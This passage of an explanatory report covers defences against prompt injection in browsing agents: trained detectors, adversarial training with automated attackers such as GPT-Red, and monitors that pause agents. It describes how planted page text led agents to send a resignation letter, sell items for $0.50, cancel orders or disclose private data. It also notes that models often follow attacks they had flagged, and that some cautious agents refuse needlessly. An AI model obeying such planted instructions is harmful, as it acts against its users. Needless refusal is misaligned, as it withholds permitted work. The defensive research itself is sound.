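BrowseSafe's detector, trained on 11,039 of the pages, had a recall of 84% and a precision of 98% on the remaining pages. PromptGuard-2's recall on the same pages was 21 to 22%. Zhang and colleagues then retrained their detector several times, each time leaving out one kind of example and testing on it. They measured the results by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

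| What the detector had not seen in training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (the usual split) | 0.905 |
| The websites in the test | 0.935 |
| The types of attack in the test | 0.863 |
| The places on the page where the attacks appeared | 0.788 |

New websites caused no trouble. New placements caused the most, so the detector had probably learned partly where attacks tend to sit.

### Training on pairs of pages

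In October 2026, Chen and colleagues at Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers released BrowseSafe++, a larger benchmark designed to remove many of these shortcuts. It contains 38,675 pairs of pages, and the pages in each pair differ only in whether the planted instructions are present.

If most attacks in a training set come from forums and most clean pages come from news sites, a detector could score well by flagging forums without learning anything about attacks. In a matched pair, both pages come from the same forum and have the same topic, layout and harmless instructions, but only one contains planted text. The detector can then learn to tell them apart only by that text.

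Chen and colleagues built the pairs as follows:

1. They collected suspicious pages that a working browser agent had read, along with the source pages of the original BrowseSafe attacks. They removed duplicates and masked personal details.
2. Three AI models each judged every page twice. A page stayed in if at least four of the six verdicts found an instruction meant to redirect an agent.
3. Another model rewrote the page around the planted text, inventing new names and prose to protect privacy. The planted text itself stayed unchanged. People reviewed about a tenth of the pages.
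4. The researchers made one version of the page with the planted text and one without it.
5. They produced all four views of both versions and checked that the planted text appeared in every view of the attacked page and that every view of the other page looked clean.

Of the finished pairs, 32,187 contain instructions from live websites, and the other 6,488 reuse BrowseSafe attacks. The pairs cover 24 types of attack and 18 placements. In about a quarter of them, the planted text is in a different language from the surrounding page, most often English on a non-English page. Chen and colleagues used 29,500 pairs for training and 9,175 for testing.

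With the training pairs they fine-tuned two small detectors, together called BrowseSafe-Guard. Each has 0.8 billion parameters. One processes text and the other screenshots. Training adjusts a detector to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. For each pair, the loss is:

L(x⁺, x⁻) = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

The symbols have these meanings:

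- x⁺ is the attacked page and x⁻ is its clean twin.
- f(x) is the detector's raw score for a page, known as a logit. A higher score means the detector considers an attack more likely.
- BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the wrong answer or an unsure one. The 1 and 0 are the correct answers for an attacked page and a clean page. The first BCE shrinks as the attacked page's score rises, and the second shrinks as the clean page's score falls.
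- m is the margin, the lead in score that the attacked page should have over its twin. It is 0.5.
- Softplus(z) equals ln(1 + eᶻ). It is close to zero when z is well below zero, and it grows steadily when z is above zero.
- λ sets how much the last term counts. It is 0.75 for the text detector and 0.5 for the screenshot detector.

The part in square brackets is the classification term. It trains the detector to classify each page on its own, since no clean twin is available in real use. The rest is the ranking term, which penalises the detector unless it scores the attacked page clearly above its twin.

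For example, suppose the text detector gives the attacked page a score of 2 and its twin −1. The classification term is then about 0.22 and the ranking term 0.06, for a total of 0.28. Now suppose another detector has learned only to treat forums as dangerous and gives both pages a score of 2. Its classification term is about 1.13 and its ranking term 0.73, for a total of 1.86. This detector could reduce the classification term by moving both scores towards zero, but the ranking term would stay at 0.73 until the detector responded to the planted text and scored the attacked page higher than its twin.

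The text detector trains on a short passage around the planted text and the matching passage from the clean twin. To scan a whole page, it scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest score as the page's score. One suspicious passage anywhere on a long page is therefore enough to flag the page.

Scanning a page in pieces raises the chance of a false alarm, because each piece can be wrongly flagged. Liu and colleagues calculated this effect for their combined text detector, which wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless comments. The pages of comments in their data had 6.7 pieces of text on average, so if mistakes on different pieces are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a page is 1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717, or about 15.5%. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by setting the threshold and measuring false positives on whole pages.

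Pairing each page with a clean twin leaves at least one possible shortcut in place. A model rewrote almost all the prose on each page, but the planted text kept its original wording. A detector could learn to flag passages whose style differs from the surrounding text, and this would distinguish the pages in each pair because the clean twin has no such passage. Testing the detector on untouched live pages would show whether this happened.

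The selection of attacks also favours detectors. The benchmark includes only attacks that a panel of AI models judged to be attacks. This excluded subtle instructions that most of the panel missed, so recall on the benchmark is probably higher than it would be against all attacks on the web.

### Scores and costs

Chen and colleagues compared BrowseSafe-Guard with the sixteen prompted models on the same test pages. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, with the false-positive rate in brackets.

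| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot | Cost per 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 (1.4%) | 93.3 (7.4%) | 93.0 (5.8%) | 93.3 (6.1%) | $0.18 (text) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 (14.3%) | 91.3 (15.1%) | 91.6 (13.8%) | not tested | $18.95–180.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 (21.0%) | 89.0 (21.2%) | 89.7 (19.1%) | not tested | $18.95–180.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 (4.0%) | 84.9 (3.8%) | 84.4 (4.8%) | not tested | $18.95–180.61 |

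The higher costs are the range for the frontier models as a group. The $0.18 is the price of renting a graphics processor to run the text detector, which takes 0.08 to 0.21 seconds per page.

Recall is missing from the table, but it follows from accuracy and the false-positive rate because the test has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages. Accuracy is then the average of two shares: the attacked pages that the detector flags (recall) and the clean pages that it passes (1 minus the false-positive rate). Rearranging gives:

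recall = 2 × accuracy − 1 + false-positive rate

On HTML, BrowseSafe-Guard has an accuracy of 98.30% and a false-positive rate of 1.35%. If the test set has equal numbers of malicious and clean pages, its recall, the share of attacks it catches, is about 98% (2 × 0.9830 − 1 + 0.0135). GPT-6 Astra has an accuracy of 91.10% and a false-positive rate of 14.32%, which gives a recall of about 96.5%. The two detectors therefore catch nearly the same share of attacks, but GPT-6 Astra wrongly flags about ten times as many clean pages.

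Claude Opus 5.5 errs in the other direction. It rarely flags a clean page, but its recall on HTML is only about 80%. (The figure is approximate because Opus 5.5 left a few percent of the pages unanswered.)

BrowseSafe-Guard's lead is less clear in the other text views. Its recall works out at about 94% on Markdown and 92% on accessibility trees, against 97% and 96% for GPT-6 Astra. BrowseSafe-Guard still has the higher F1 because it raises far fewer false alarms, but a developer who cared only about missed attacks would choose GPT-6 Astra for those views.

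Chen and colleagues also report results for a stricter threshold, which brings BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate to around 1% in every text view. On HTML, recall barely drops, staying at about 97%. On Markdown and accessibility trees, the F1 scores imply a recall of about 84%, so the detector misses roughly one attack in six.

That 84% matches the recall of the original BrowseSafe detector on HTML in 2025. But the two tests used different pages and attacks, so neither this match nor the rise to 98% on HTML measures progress exactly.

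The comparison with general models needs similar caution, because BrowseSafe-Guard trained on 29,500 pairs from the same benchmark, while the general models had only a prompt. Zhang and colleagues said that most of the models in their earlier test would equal or beat their detector after the same training. The results do show that training on good examples can make a very small model competitive with a frontier model at a hundredth of the cost or less. But the small model's scores come from attacks collected in the same way as its training data, and new combinations of attack type, placement and goal keep appearing on live websites. The collection had 481 combinations at the end of 2025 and 614 by late September 2026. Attackers can also revise their text until it gets past a particular detector.

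On screenshots, the best prompted model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with an F1 of 78.7 and a false-positive rate of 28%. GPT-5.4 nano scored only 37.5 on screenshots but 78.4 in its best text view. Chen and colleagues tested only four general models on screenshots, none of them among the strongest, so BrowseSafe-Guard's 15-point lead may be smaller against a frontier model.

### Why page views catch different attacks

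A detector can recognise an attack in one view and miss the same words in another. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, caught 74% of attacks in its best text view, and 88% when a flag in any of the three text views counted. It flagged almost a fifth of the attacks in that larger group in only one of the three views.

Scanning every view also includes the false alarms from every view. GPT-OSS wrongly flagged 35% of clean accessibility trees, so a rule that acts on any flag must have a false-positive rate of at least 35%. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues combined different text detectors, the false-positive rates nearly added up because each detector tended to flag different harmless text.

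Markdown hides some attacks more than others. Recall dropped by 14 to 16 percentage points for three types: preference overrides, which try to replace what the user wants; tool-availability lures, which involve the tools the agent supposedly has; and role manipulation, which tries to give the agent a new job. It dropped by only about four points for attacks that openly tell the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

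The planted words were still there in Markdown, so the detectors had probably been using the code around them. HTML shows whether a passage is in a comment, a menu or a form, and Markdown removes much of that context. A blunt order to ignore earlier instructions stands out even without that context, but a sentence about the agent's role can look like ordinary text. The test also cut Markdown pages off at 40,000 characters, which may have removed planted text near the end of long pages and caused part of the drop.

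The ranking of models changes with the view as well. GPT-5.5 had a higher F1 than Claude Sonnet 5 on HTML but a lower one on Markdown. A developer therefore needs scores for the view the scanner will receive. Even if the agent works from Markdown, the harness can often give the scanner the original HTML, where BrowseSafe-Guard does best.

BrowseSafe++ has no attacks that exist in only one view, because Chen and colleagues kept only pairs whose planted text appeared in all four views. WAInjectBench includes such attacks. In its pop-up attack, the text detectors together caught about 1% of the planted text, while GPT-4o caught 75% of the same attacks from screenshots, where a strange box over the page is easy to see. Another attack changes the page's pixels in ways people do not notice. All of Liu and colleagues' image detectors combined caught only 13% of those screenshots and wrongly flagged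 17% of harmless ones.

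## Training the agent to ignore planted instructions

When a scanner misses a planted instruction, the outcome depends on how the model responds to it. Adversarial training is meant to improve that response on every page the agent reads, including pages that no filter or scanner flagged.

Training has to teach an agent to follow the instructions on a web page that serve the user's task and ignore those that would replace that task. An agent that ignored every instruction could never finish a purchase.

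### The training cycle

Adversarial training repeats three steps:

1. Developers search for attacks that work on the current model. The model learns little from attacks it already resists.
2. They train the model on those attacks, rewarding it for staying on the user's task.
3. They search again, this time against the newly trained model. The old attacks now mostly fail, so they say little about its remaining weaknesses.

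OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on an early browsing agent, describes outside testers in twenty countries who tried to get past the agent's safeguards. But human testing is slow, and training needs a large and varied supply of attacks, so OpenAI trained a model to do much of the search for attacks.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

The attacker that found the resignation-letter exploit is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries things, receives a reward when they work and gradually does more of what earned the reward. In its December 2025 post, OpenAI describes how the attacker tries out an attack before committing to it:

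1. The attacker drafts a text to plant, aimed at a particular harmful action such as sending an email or transferring money.
2. It sends the draft to a simulator, which works out how the browsing agent would behave if it came across the text.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the draft and runs the simulation again, usually several times.
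5. It commits to a final version and learns from whether that version succeeds.

The record shows how far the agent got and why it stopped, which helps the attacker more than a pass or fail result would. OpenAI does not show users its models' full reasoning, so outside attackers have less to learn from. It hopes this advantage will let it find weaknesses before they do.

Reinforcement learning suits this search because many harmful tasks take a long time, and an attack's success may not be clear until the end. Most earlier automated testing looked for simple failures, such as a particular phrase in the output or a single wrong use of a tool. OpenAI's attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

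OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the best attacks, giving priority to those that still work. It also uses the records to improve the surrounding safeguards. If OpenAI sees real attackers using a new technique, it can imitate it and repeat the same cycle.

### Training attacker and defenders together

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a stronger attacker, trained alongside a varied group of defender models in an arrangement known as self-play. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, while the defenders earned theirs for resisting the attack and completing their original task. A defender could not earn its reward by refusing to do anything, because it would fail the task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

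Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counted as success. OpenAI used as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest runs of post-training (the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text). It then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train each of OpenAI's production models since GPT-5.3.

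To test GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios, OpenAI recreated the test from a public competition in indirect prompt injection, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, and human testers found one in 13%. One successful attack is enough for a scenario to count, so both figures depend partly on how many attempts each side made.

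Eight months earlier, Anthropic had written that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. Both companies may be right, because GPT-Red came later and OpenAI's test fixed in advance where the attacker could write and what it had to achieve. Such a test measures skill within a known kind of attack better than it measures the ability to invent a new one.

Attacks developed in simulation can also work on live systems. GPT-Red developed its attacks on a simulated copy of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. The real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell, also for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

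### Rewards for recognising an attack

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. It plants instructions in simulated web content and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply. Some of the instructions are written to sound urgent or authoritative, so Claude has to learn to refuse them regardless of their tone.

A model rewarded for recognizing attacks, as well as for refusing to follow them, can warn the user when it detects one. But if nearly every suspicious-looking page in training contained an attack, the model could learn to treat harmless pages as attacks too. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement how it balances malicious and harmless pages in its training data. It does report that 8.0% of attempts in an internal test still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 without other safeguards, and that adding safeguards lowered this rate.

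### A published training objective

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their rewards in words, but the academic paper *SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) gives a full training objective. It uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input, one better than the other.

They start with an ordinary training example that has an instruction and some text to apply it to. They then insert an unrelated instruction into the text. The better response carries out the original instruction and the worse one carries out the planted one, so nobody has to judge the responses by hand. A pair for a shopping agent might look like this:

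| Part of the pair | Example |
|---|---|
| User's request | Summarise the customer reviews of this kettle |
| Text from the page | Four reviews, the last of which ends by asking for a poem about the sea |
| Preferred response | A short summary: the kettle boils quickly, but the lid is stiff |
| Rejected response | A poem about the sea |

For each pair, training reduces this loss:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

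The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the whole input, made up of the user's request and the page text with the planted instruction.
- y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to input x.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
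- β controls how far the model has to move from the frozen copy to bring the loss down. A smaller β calls for a larger change.

Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. The loss falls as the preferred response's fraction rises relative to the rejected one's.

Suppose the summary has a log-probability of −40 before training and the poem has −30, using natural logarithms. The model is then about 22,000 times as likely to write the poem as the summary. Both fractions equal 1 at the start, so the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. After some training, the summary is at −38 and the poem at −48. The summary has gained 2 and the poem has lost 18, a difference of 20. With β at 0.1, the loss is −log σ(2), or about 0.13, and the model is now about 22,000 times as likely to write the summary as the poem.

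Most of the improvement in this example comes from making the poem less likely. StruQ, an older method by some of the same researchers, trained the model only on good responses, so its objective did not directly penalise the bad one.

SecAlign also uses reserved markers to separate the user's request from the page text. Ordinary code deletes any copies of the markers from the page, so an attacker cannot fake the boundary. Whether the model ignores instructions in the page text still depends on its training.

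Chen and Zharmagambetov's team reported that a range of attacks, including some much more sophisticated than those in the training data, succeeded less than 10% of the time, while the models stayed about as useful as before. Their follow-up, *Meta SecAlign* (2025), applied an improved version of the method to Meta's open Llama models. It varied where the planted instruction appeared in the text, which stops a model from learning to ignore whatever comes last. The training data consisted of general instructions rather than browsing tasks, yet the resistance carried over to tool use and web navigation.

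That is encouraging, but a training pair like the one above covers only a single response. A browsing agent may encounter an attack after thirty clicks, when the user's request is far back in its input. The rule that the agent should never follow instructions in page text is also too strict for some tasks. If a user asks the agent to do what their accountant requests in an email, the agent has to treat part of that email as instructions.

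### Early results without other safeguards

Operator's system card from January 2025 reports that OpenAI tested the agent on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. The model was susceptible in 62% of them with no mitigations, 47% with protective prompting alone, and 23% in its final form.

OpenAI picked scenarios in which attacks had succeeded before, so these percentages do not estimate how often Operator would have failed in ordinary use. There were also so few scenarios that each one moves the result by about three percentage points. The company reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning, and a separate monitor caught that one.

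OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) breaks the results down by type of attack. The table gives the share of cases in which the model resisted. Operator ran first on GPT-4o and later on o3, a newer model.

| Type of attack | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | not given | not given | 99.5% |
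| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was better than its predecessor, Operator with o3, at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse on both tests of data theft in the visual browser. It failed the last test a third of the time, compared with a quarter for Operator. A single average would have hidden this decline in resistance to the attacks that could harm users most.

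The 99.5% result does not show that text browsers are safer than visual ones, because the visual attacks were probably harder. OpenAI generated the text examples synthetically but based the visual test of irrelevant instructions on weaknesses that testers had found.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports each model's scores on two tests of robustness to known attacks. One test plants instructions in the output of connectors, which link a model to outside services. The other uses stronger attacks through search results and function calls, which are requests from the model to other software.

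| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Search and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | not given | 91.0% |

GPT-5.4 resisted nearly all the attacks in the connector test, but the stronger attacks still succeeded about 30% of the time. OpenAI has since retired both tests because recent models score too well on them.

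GPT-Red is a harder test, because it writes new attacks for the model under test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, the flagship GPT-5.6 model, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest. Luna resisted these attacks best but had the lowest score of the three in the search test, so which model is safest depends on the attack.

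Sol failed in about 0.05% of attempts when the attacker was the user. Indirect attacks, which use planted text, succeeded roughly 75 times as often, so a low failure rate against direct attacks is weak evidence that a browsing agent is safe.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, withstood 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attempts, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker's success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenfold drop.

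GPT-Red helped train these models as well as test them, though, so the test partly measures how well they resist an attacker they were trained against. The security company Gray Swan supplied another test, with 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold drop. The two tests measure different things, so the drops are not directly comparable, but the results against the outside attacks are still less favorable. OpenAI also ran the Astra part of this test on a version with safeguards enabled, so training may not account for the whole drop.

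Astra's results may not hold for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. Mowshowitz (2026), summarising OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks get worse during its testing and adjusted the conditions under which the models refuse high-risk requests. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get forbidden help from a model, so this finding does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra is easier to hijack through a web page. But a newer model can lose some of the resistance that developers trained into an older one, so they have to measure it again for every release.

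### The cost to legitimate use

A model can also score well on these tests by doing less of what users ask. OpenAI says it checked GPT-5.6 for this with general capability tests and tasks designed to reveal needless refusals, and found the model's normal abilities unaffected. Its post on GPT-Red gives no figures for the refusal tests, so readers cannot compare the gain in security with any loss of usefulness on ordinary tasks.

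Operator's card shows how large such a loss can be. In a standard test of chat requests, Operator avoided needless refusals in 55% of cases, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI deliberately made Operator cautious about harmful requests from users, so the lower figure is not a result of training against planted instructions. However, training that rewards refusal could have a similar effect if developers do not also reward finishing the task.

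### Recognising an attack and following it anyway

*BrowseSafe++*, the benchmark of paired web pages, tested fifteen models to see whether a model that can recognise a planted instruction also ignores it. Each model saw the same attacked page in two separate calls. In one, it classified the page as safe or malicious. In the other, it carried out a user's task on the page, and GPT-5.4 judged whether its answer or tool calls followed the planted instruction.

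In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in the classification test. Failure to recognize the attack therefore explains only about a quarter of these cases.

The pattern varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged the page and followed the instruction on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, followed the instruction without flagging the page on 19% of pages, so better recognition might have helped it more.

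Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 69% of the clean pages in the Markdown view used for this comparison, and Sonnet 5 flagged 21%. Some of the flags on attacked pages must therefore also have come from a general tendency to flag pages rather than from spotting the planted text.

The detection scores imply that the fifteen models flagged, on average, roughly 79% of all attacked Markdown pages. Among the attacks that the models followed, the share flagged was 74%. It should have been much lower if recognising an attack usually protected a model. The comparison is rough because models that followed more instructions count for more in the 74%, but it suggests that the ability to classify a page gave little protection during the task itself.

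The model is told to look for attacks in the classification call, but in the task call it has to notice them without a reminder while doing something else, such as finding a price or writing a summary. Training a model to recognise attacks may therefore not be enough. Training has to reward the right behaviour in the middle of a task, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods do.

In this test, following an instruction also did not always mean that the attack succeeded. In another *BrowseSafe++* experiment, a checker tested whether the attacker's goal had been achieved. The original planted instructions succeeded against Sonnet 5 on only 2% of tasks, far below the 19.7% in the comparison above. The experiments used different set-ups, but part of the gap probably comes from agents that began to follow an instruction without completing the attack.

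The result also suggests that a developer could add a simple defence by asking the same model to classify each page in a separate call before the agent acts on it. With Sonnet 5, this would probably catch most of the attacks the agent would otherwise follow, since the model flags about 98% of attacked Markdown pages. But it would also wrongly flag about a fifth of harmless pages, so a specialised scanner may be the better choice.

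### Relying on training alone

Even if only 0.21% of attempts succeed, a million attempts as strong as GPT-Red's would produce about 2,100 hijackings. Real attackers may be weaker than GPT-Red, but they can send a planted email to many people at almost no cost and try again when it fails.

A model can also resist a strong attacker on average and still have a serious weakness in a setting that the attacker did not explore. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and let them find a simulated message board where other posts urged them to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, though it had resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attempts. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message-board test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure is not an estimate of everyday risk. GPT-6 Astra followed none of the instructions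 on the board.

Training against planted instructions also does little about false information that contains no instruction, such as the fraudulent ticket offer in Schlichtkrull's example.

Retraining also takes time. When a new attack appears, the developer has to find examples, train a new version, check that it has not lost other abilities and release it. OpenAI said it could quickly update ChatGPT agent's automated monitors and filters when it learned of new attacks. These can protect users while the next model is in training, and they can stop a harmful action even after the model has selected it.

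## Monitors that pause the agent and call the user

When an agent has started to follow planted instructions, an output monitor can prevent harm by pausing it before it acts and handing control back to the user. The user knows whether the task included, for example, a resignation letter. This works only if the monitor pauses the agent in time and the user looks at the screen and makes the right decision.

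### Operator's injection monitor

OpenAI ran its early browsing agent, Operator, with a separate monitor for planted instructions:

1. The harness takes a screenshot of the current page for the agent.
2. The monitor checks the current screen for planted instructions.
3. If it finds nothing suspicious, the run continues and the user notices nothing.
4. If it finds a likely attack, it suspends the run and shows the user a warning.
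5. The user looks at the page and decides whether the agent should carry on.

Like a content scanner, the monitor detects attacks from what is on the page, but it stops the agent instead of removing the text. Operator's model also works from screenshots, so the monitor has the same view as the agent.

OpenAI tuned the monitor for high recall and tested it on a set built around 77 injection attempts from its testers' sessions. The monitor caught 76 of them (99%). The one it missed was a borderline case, and Operator did not fall for it. Precision was 90%, which implies about eight false alarms. Precision would be much lower in everyday use, where attacks are rarer. The monitor raised 46 false alarms on 13,704 harmless screens from Operator's normal operation.

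After one testing session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day, faster than it could have retrained the agent. The jump also shows that the 99% applies to attacks OpenAI already knew about. The monitor missed about one attack in five before the update, and an attacker with a new method would face a monitor not yet updated for it. OpenAI does not say whether it held any attacks back from the update to test the monitor on afterwards.

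In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model. OpenAI's addendum on this version (2025) calls the monitor the "primary layer of defense" and reports that the monitor had not changed, so there is no new recall figure. On its own, the new model was susceptible in 20% of OpenAI's test scenarios and the old one in 23%, a difference of about one scenario.

ChatGPT agent, which followed in July 2025, had several automated monitors and filters. OpenAI described them without giving their recall or false-positive rates.

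### The chance of a needless pause

The monitor's 46 false alarms in 13,704 screens come to 0.34% per screen. A user cares more about the rate per task, and one task can involve many screens. If false alarms on different screens are independent, the chance of at least one in a task of n screens is:

1 − (1 − 0.00336)ⁿ

A monitor that rarely interrupts on a single screen would still interrupt about 3% of 10-screen tasks, 15% of 50-screen tasks and 49% of 200-screen tasks.

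The screens are probably not independent, though. An agent that scrolls down a page produces several nearly identical screenshots, and a harmless passage that triggers the monitor once will probably trigger it again. False alarms would then be concentrated in fewer tasks. At 50 screens per task, the 13,704 screens would make up about 274 tasks. If each of the 46 false alarms fell in a different task, 17% of tasks would have a needless pause, compared with only about 3% if the alarms came in groups of five, with each group in its own task.

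Some users could also get needless pauses often and others almost never, because an agent that sorts email reads far more text that looks like instructions than one that checks the weather.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) measured how false alarms build up when models check a chain of reasoning one step at a time. A single flagged step counted as a flag on the whole chain. The weakest checker, DeepSeek V4 Flash, flagged 82% of the sound chains, while Claude Fable 5 flagged 3%. Spotting planted text is a different task from checking reasoning, but false alarms build up in the same way, and how much they do depends heavily on the quality of the monitor.

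### Watching for a change of direction

A monitor that reads the screen can miss an attack whose wording it does not recognise. Franklin and colleagues proposed that output monitors look for abnormal shifts in behaviour instead. A hijacked agent has to do something for the attacker, however the planted text is worded. An agent that abandons an out-of-office reply to write to the CEO, for example, has visibly departed from its task.

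An agent's drift towards an attacker's goal is hard to see in any single step. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studied runs in which an agent drifted this way using only legitimate tools. The best of nine measures of individual steps had an AUROC of 0.73. A model that scored the same runs on whether the agent kept to its role, its goal and the available evidence reached 0.97 to 0.99.

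Their monitor, RGE (role, goal, evidence), makes these comparisons while the agent is running:

1. Before the run, a language model turns the user's request into a list of things the agent must accomplish.
2. After each step, the model fills in a fixed set of fields about it, such as whether the step widened the task or came after the task was finished.
3. Ordinary code converts the fields into three deviation scores and combines them into one number, u.
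4. The code updates a running total, s, and raises an alarm if u or s crosses its threshold. Some severe patterns also trigger an alarm directly.

The running total after step t is:

s_t = γ · s_{t−1} + u_t

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes old deviations fade. Suppose γ is 0.8, the threshold for s is 0.5, and an agent deviates by 0.2 at every step. Then s rises from 0.20 to 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59, which triggers the alarm at the fourth step. A single deviation of 0.2 would fade without an alarm. Accumulating deviations this way avoids some needless pauses, but it lets a slowly drifting agent take a few extra steps before the alarm.

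He and colleagues tested RGE on 248 runs that averaged about eight steps. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and from two sets of financial and medical questions. When either of the two larger models filled in the fields, F1 for detecting drift was above 93% in all three groups, and at least 95.8% of harmless runs finished without an alarm. The samples are small, however, and on OSWorld one false alarm in 24 harmless runs would give the 95.8% figure.

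RGE did much worse, with a median F1 of 18%, when the agent only appeared to be making progress, for example by rechecking the same evidence or continuing after it had finished. Desktop tasks were easier because the screen usually shows when a job is done. The same should hold for a purchase in a browser, but not for open-ended research, where careful checking and aimless checking look alike.

*DriftNet* describes a small detector that reads the log of an agent's tool calls, including the agent's written reasoning, and checks whether each action involves an address or site outside the user's known contacts and domains. The detector then gives a verdict on the whole run and labels each step as harmless, the point where the attack entered, an action that serves the attacker, or an attack that the agent resisted. The paper reports results for web tasks separately.

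On 304 web runs, the detector's recall was 100% and its false-positive rate was 3.9%, the highest of the five domains tested. The extra false alarms probably occurred because ordinary browsing often leads to unfamiliar sites. Across all domains, recall was 98.5%, and the detector flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent saw an attack and resisted it. A monitor that looks only for planted text could pause all of those runs unnecessarily.

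A simpler detector that counted outside recipients and suspicious keywords caught 90% of the runs in which the agent served the attacker from the attack until the end. It caught only 11% of the runs in which the agent obeyed for a step or two and then returned to its task, and 17% of those in which the agent acted on the instructions after a delay. DriftNet caught 99% of the runs with brief obedience and 93% of those with delayed obedience.

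These scores probably overstate how well DriftNet would do in real browsing. One model wrote all the runs, which have at most 11 steps and consist of tool calls rather than clicks on screenshots. Each run also takes place in an invented world with its own names and companies, and looking up a run's world was enough to classify 87% of them correctly. This shortcut may have raised the score for whole runs, but it cannot explain how well DriftNet located individual steps.

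### How long detection takes

DriftNet reads finished logs, so it can use later steps to judge earlier ones, which a live monitor cannot do. In the test of reasoning checkers, the models missed 42% of faulty chains when given only the steps so far and 38% when given the complete chain.

A monitor may also have very little time to pause the agent. *AgentSentry* (2026) traced attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and calendars. In most runs, the planted instructions could affect the agent's next action. In a smaller group of runs, the alarm came one or two turns later.

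*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured the timing of alarms on runs by coding agents. Its early intervention rate is the share of detected runs in which the first alarm comes at the first harmful step or within the next three. A set of 847 pattern-matching rules had a recall of 86%, but its early intervention rate was 0.23, no better than the 0.24 expected from random timing. More than three-quarters of the rules' alarms were reactions to harmless code, before the agent had done anything wrong, but they still counted towards recall. Detectors that judged the meaning of the steps did up to four times better on timing.

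An alarm raised before any harm occurs can also be a correct prediction. The monitor in *SafetyDrift* (2026) estimates how likely an agent is to break a safety rule, based on how risky its current state is. It flagged 36 of the 38 runs that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps in advance, but also 4 of the 34 safe runs. Early alarms are useful only if the monitor leaves most safe runs unflagged, which recall does not measure.

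Neither study tested hijacked browsing agents, which may do harm in fewer than three steps. The agent in the resignation example needed only one click to send the letter. An alarm on the next step would count as early by StepShield's measure, even though the CEO would already have the letter.

### Watch mode

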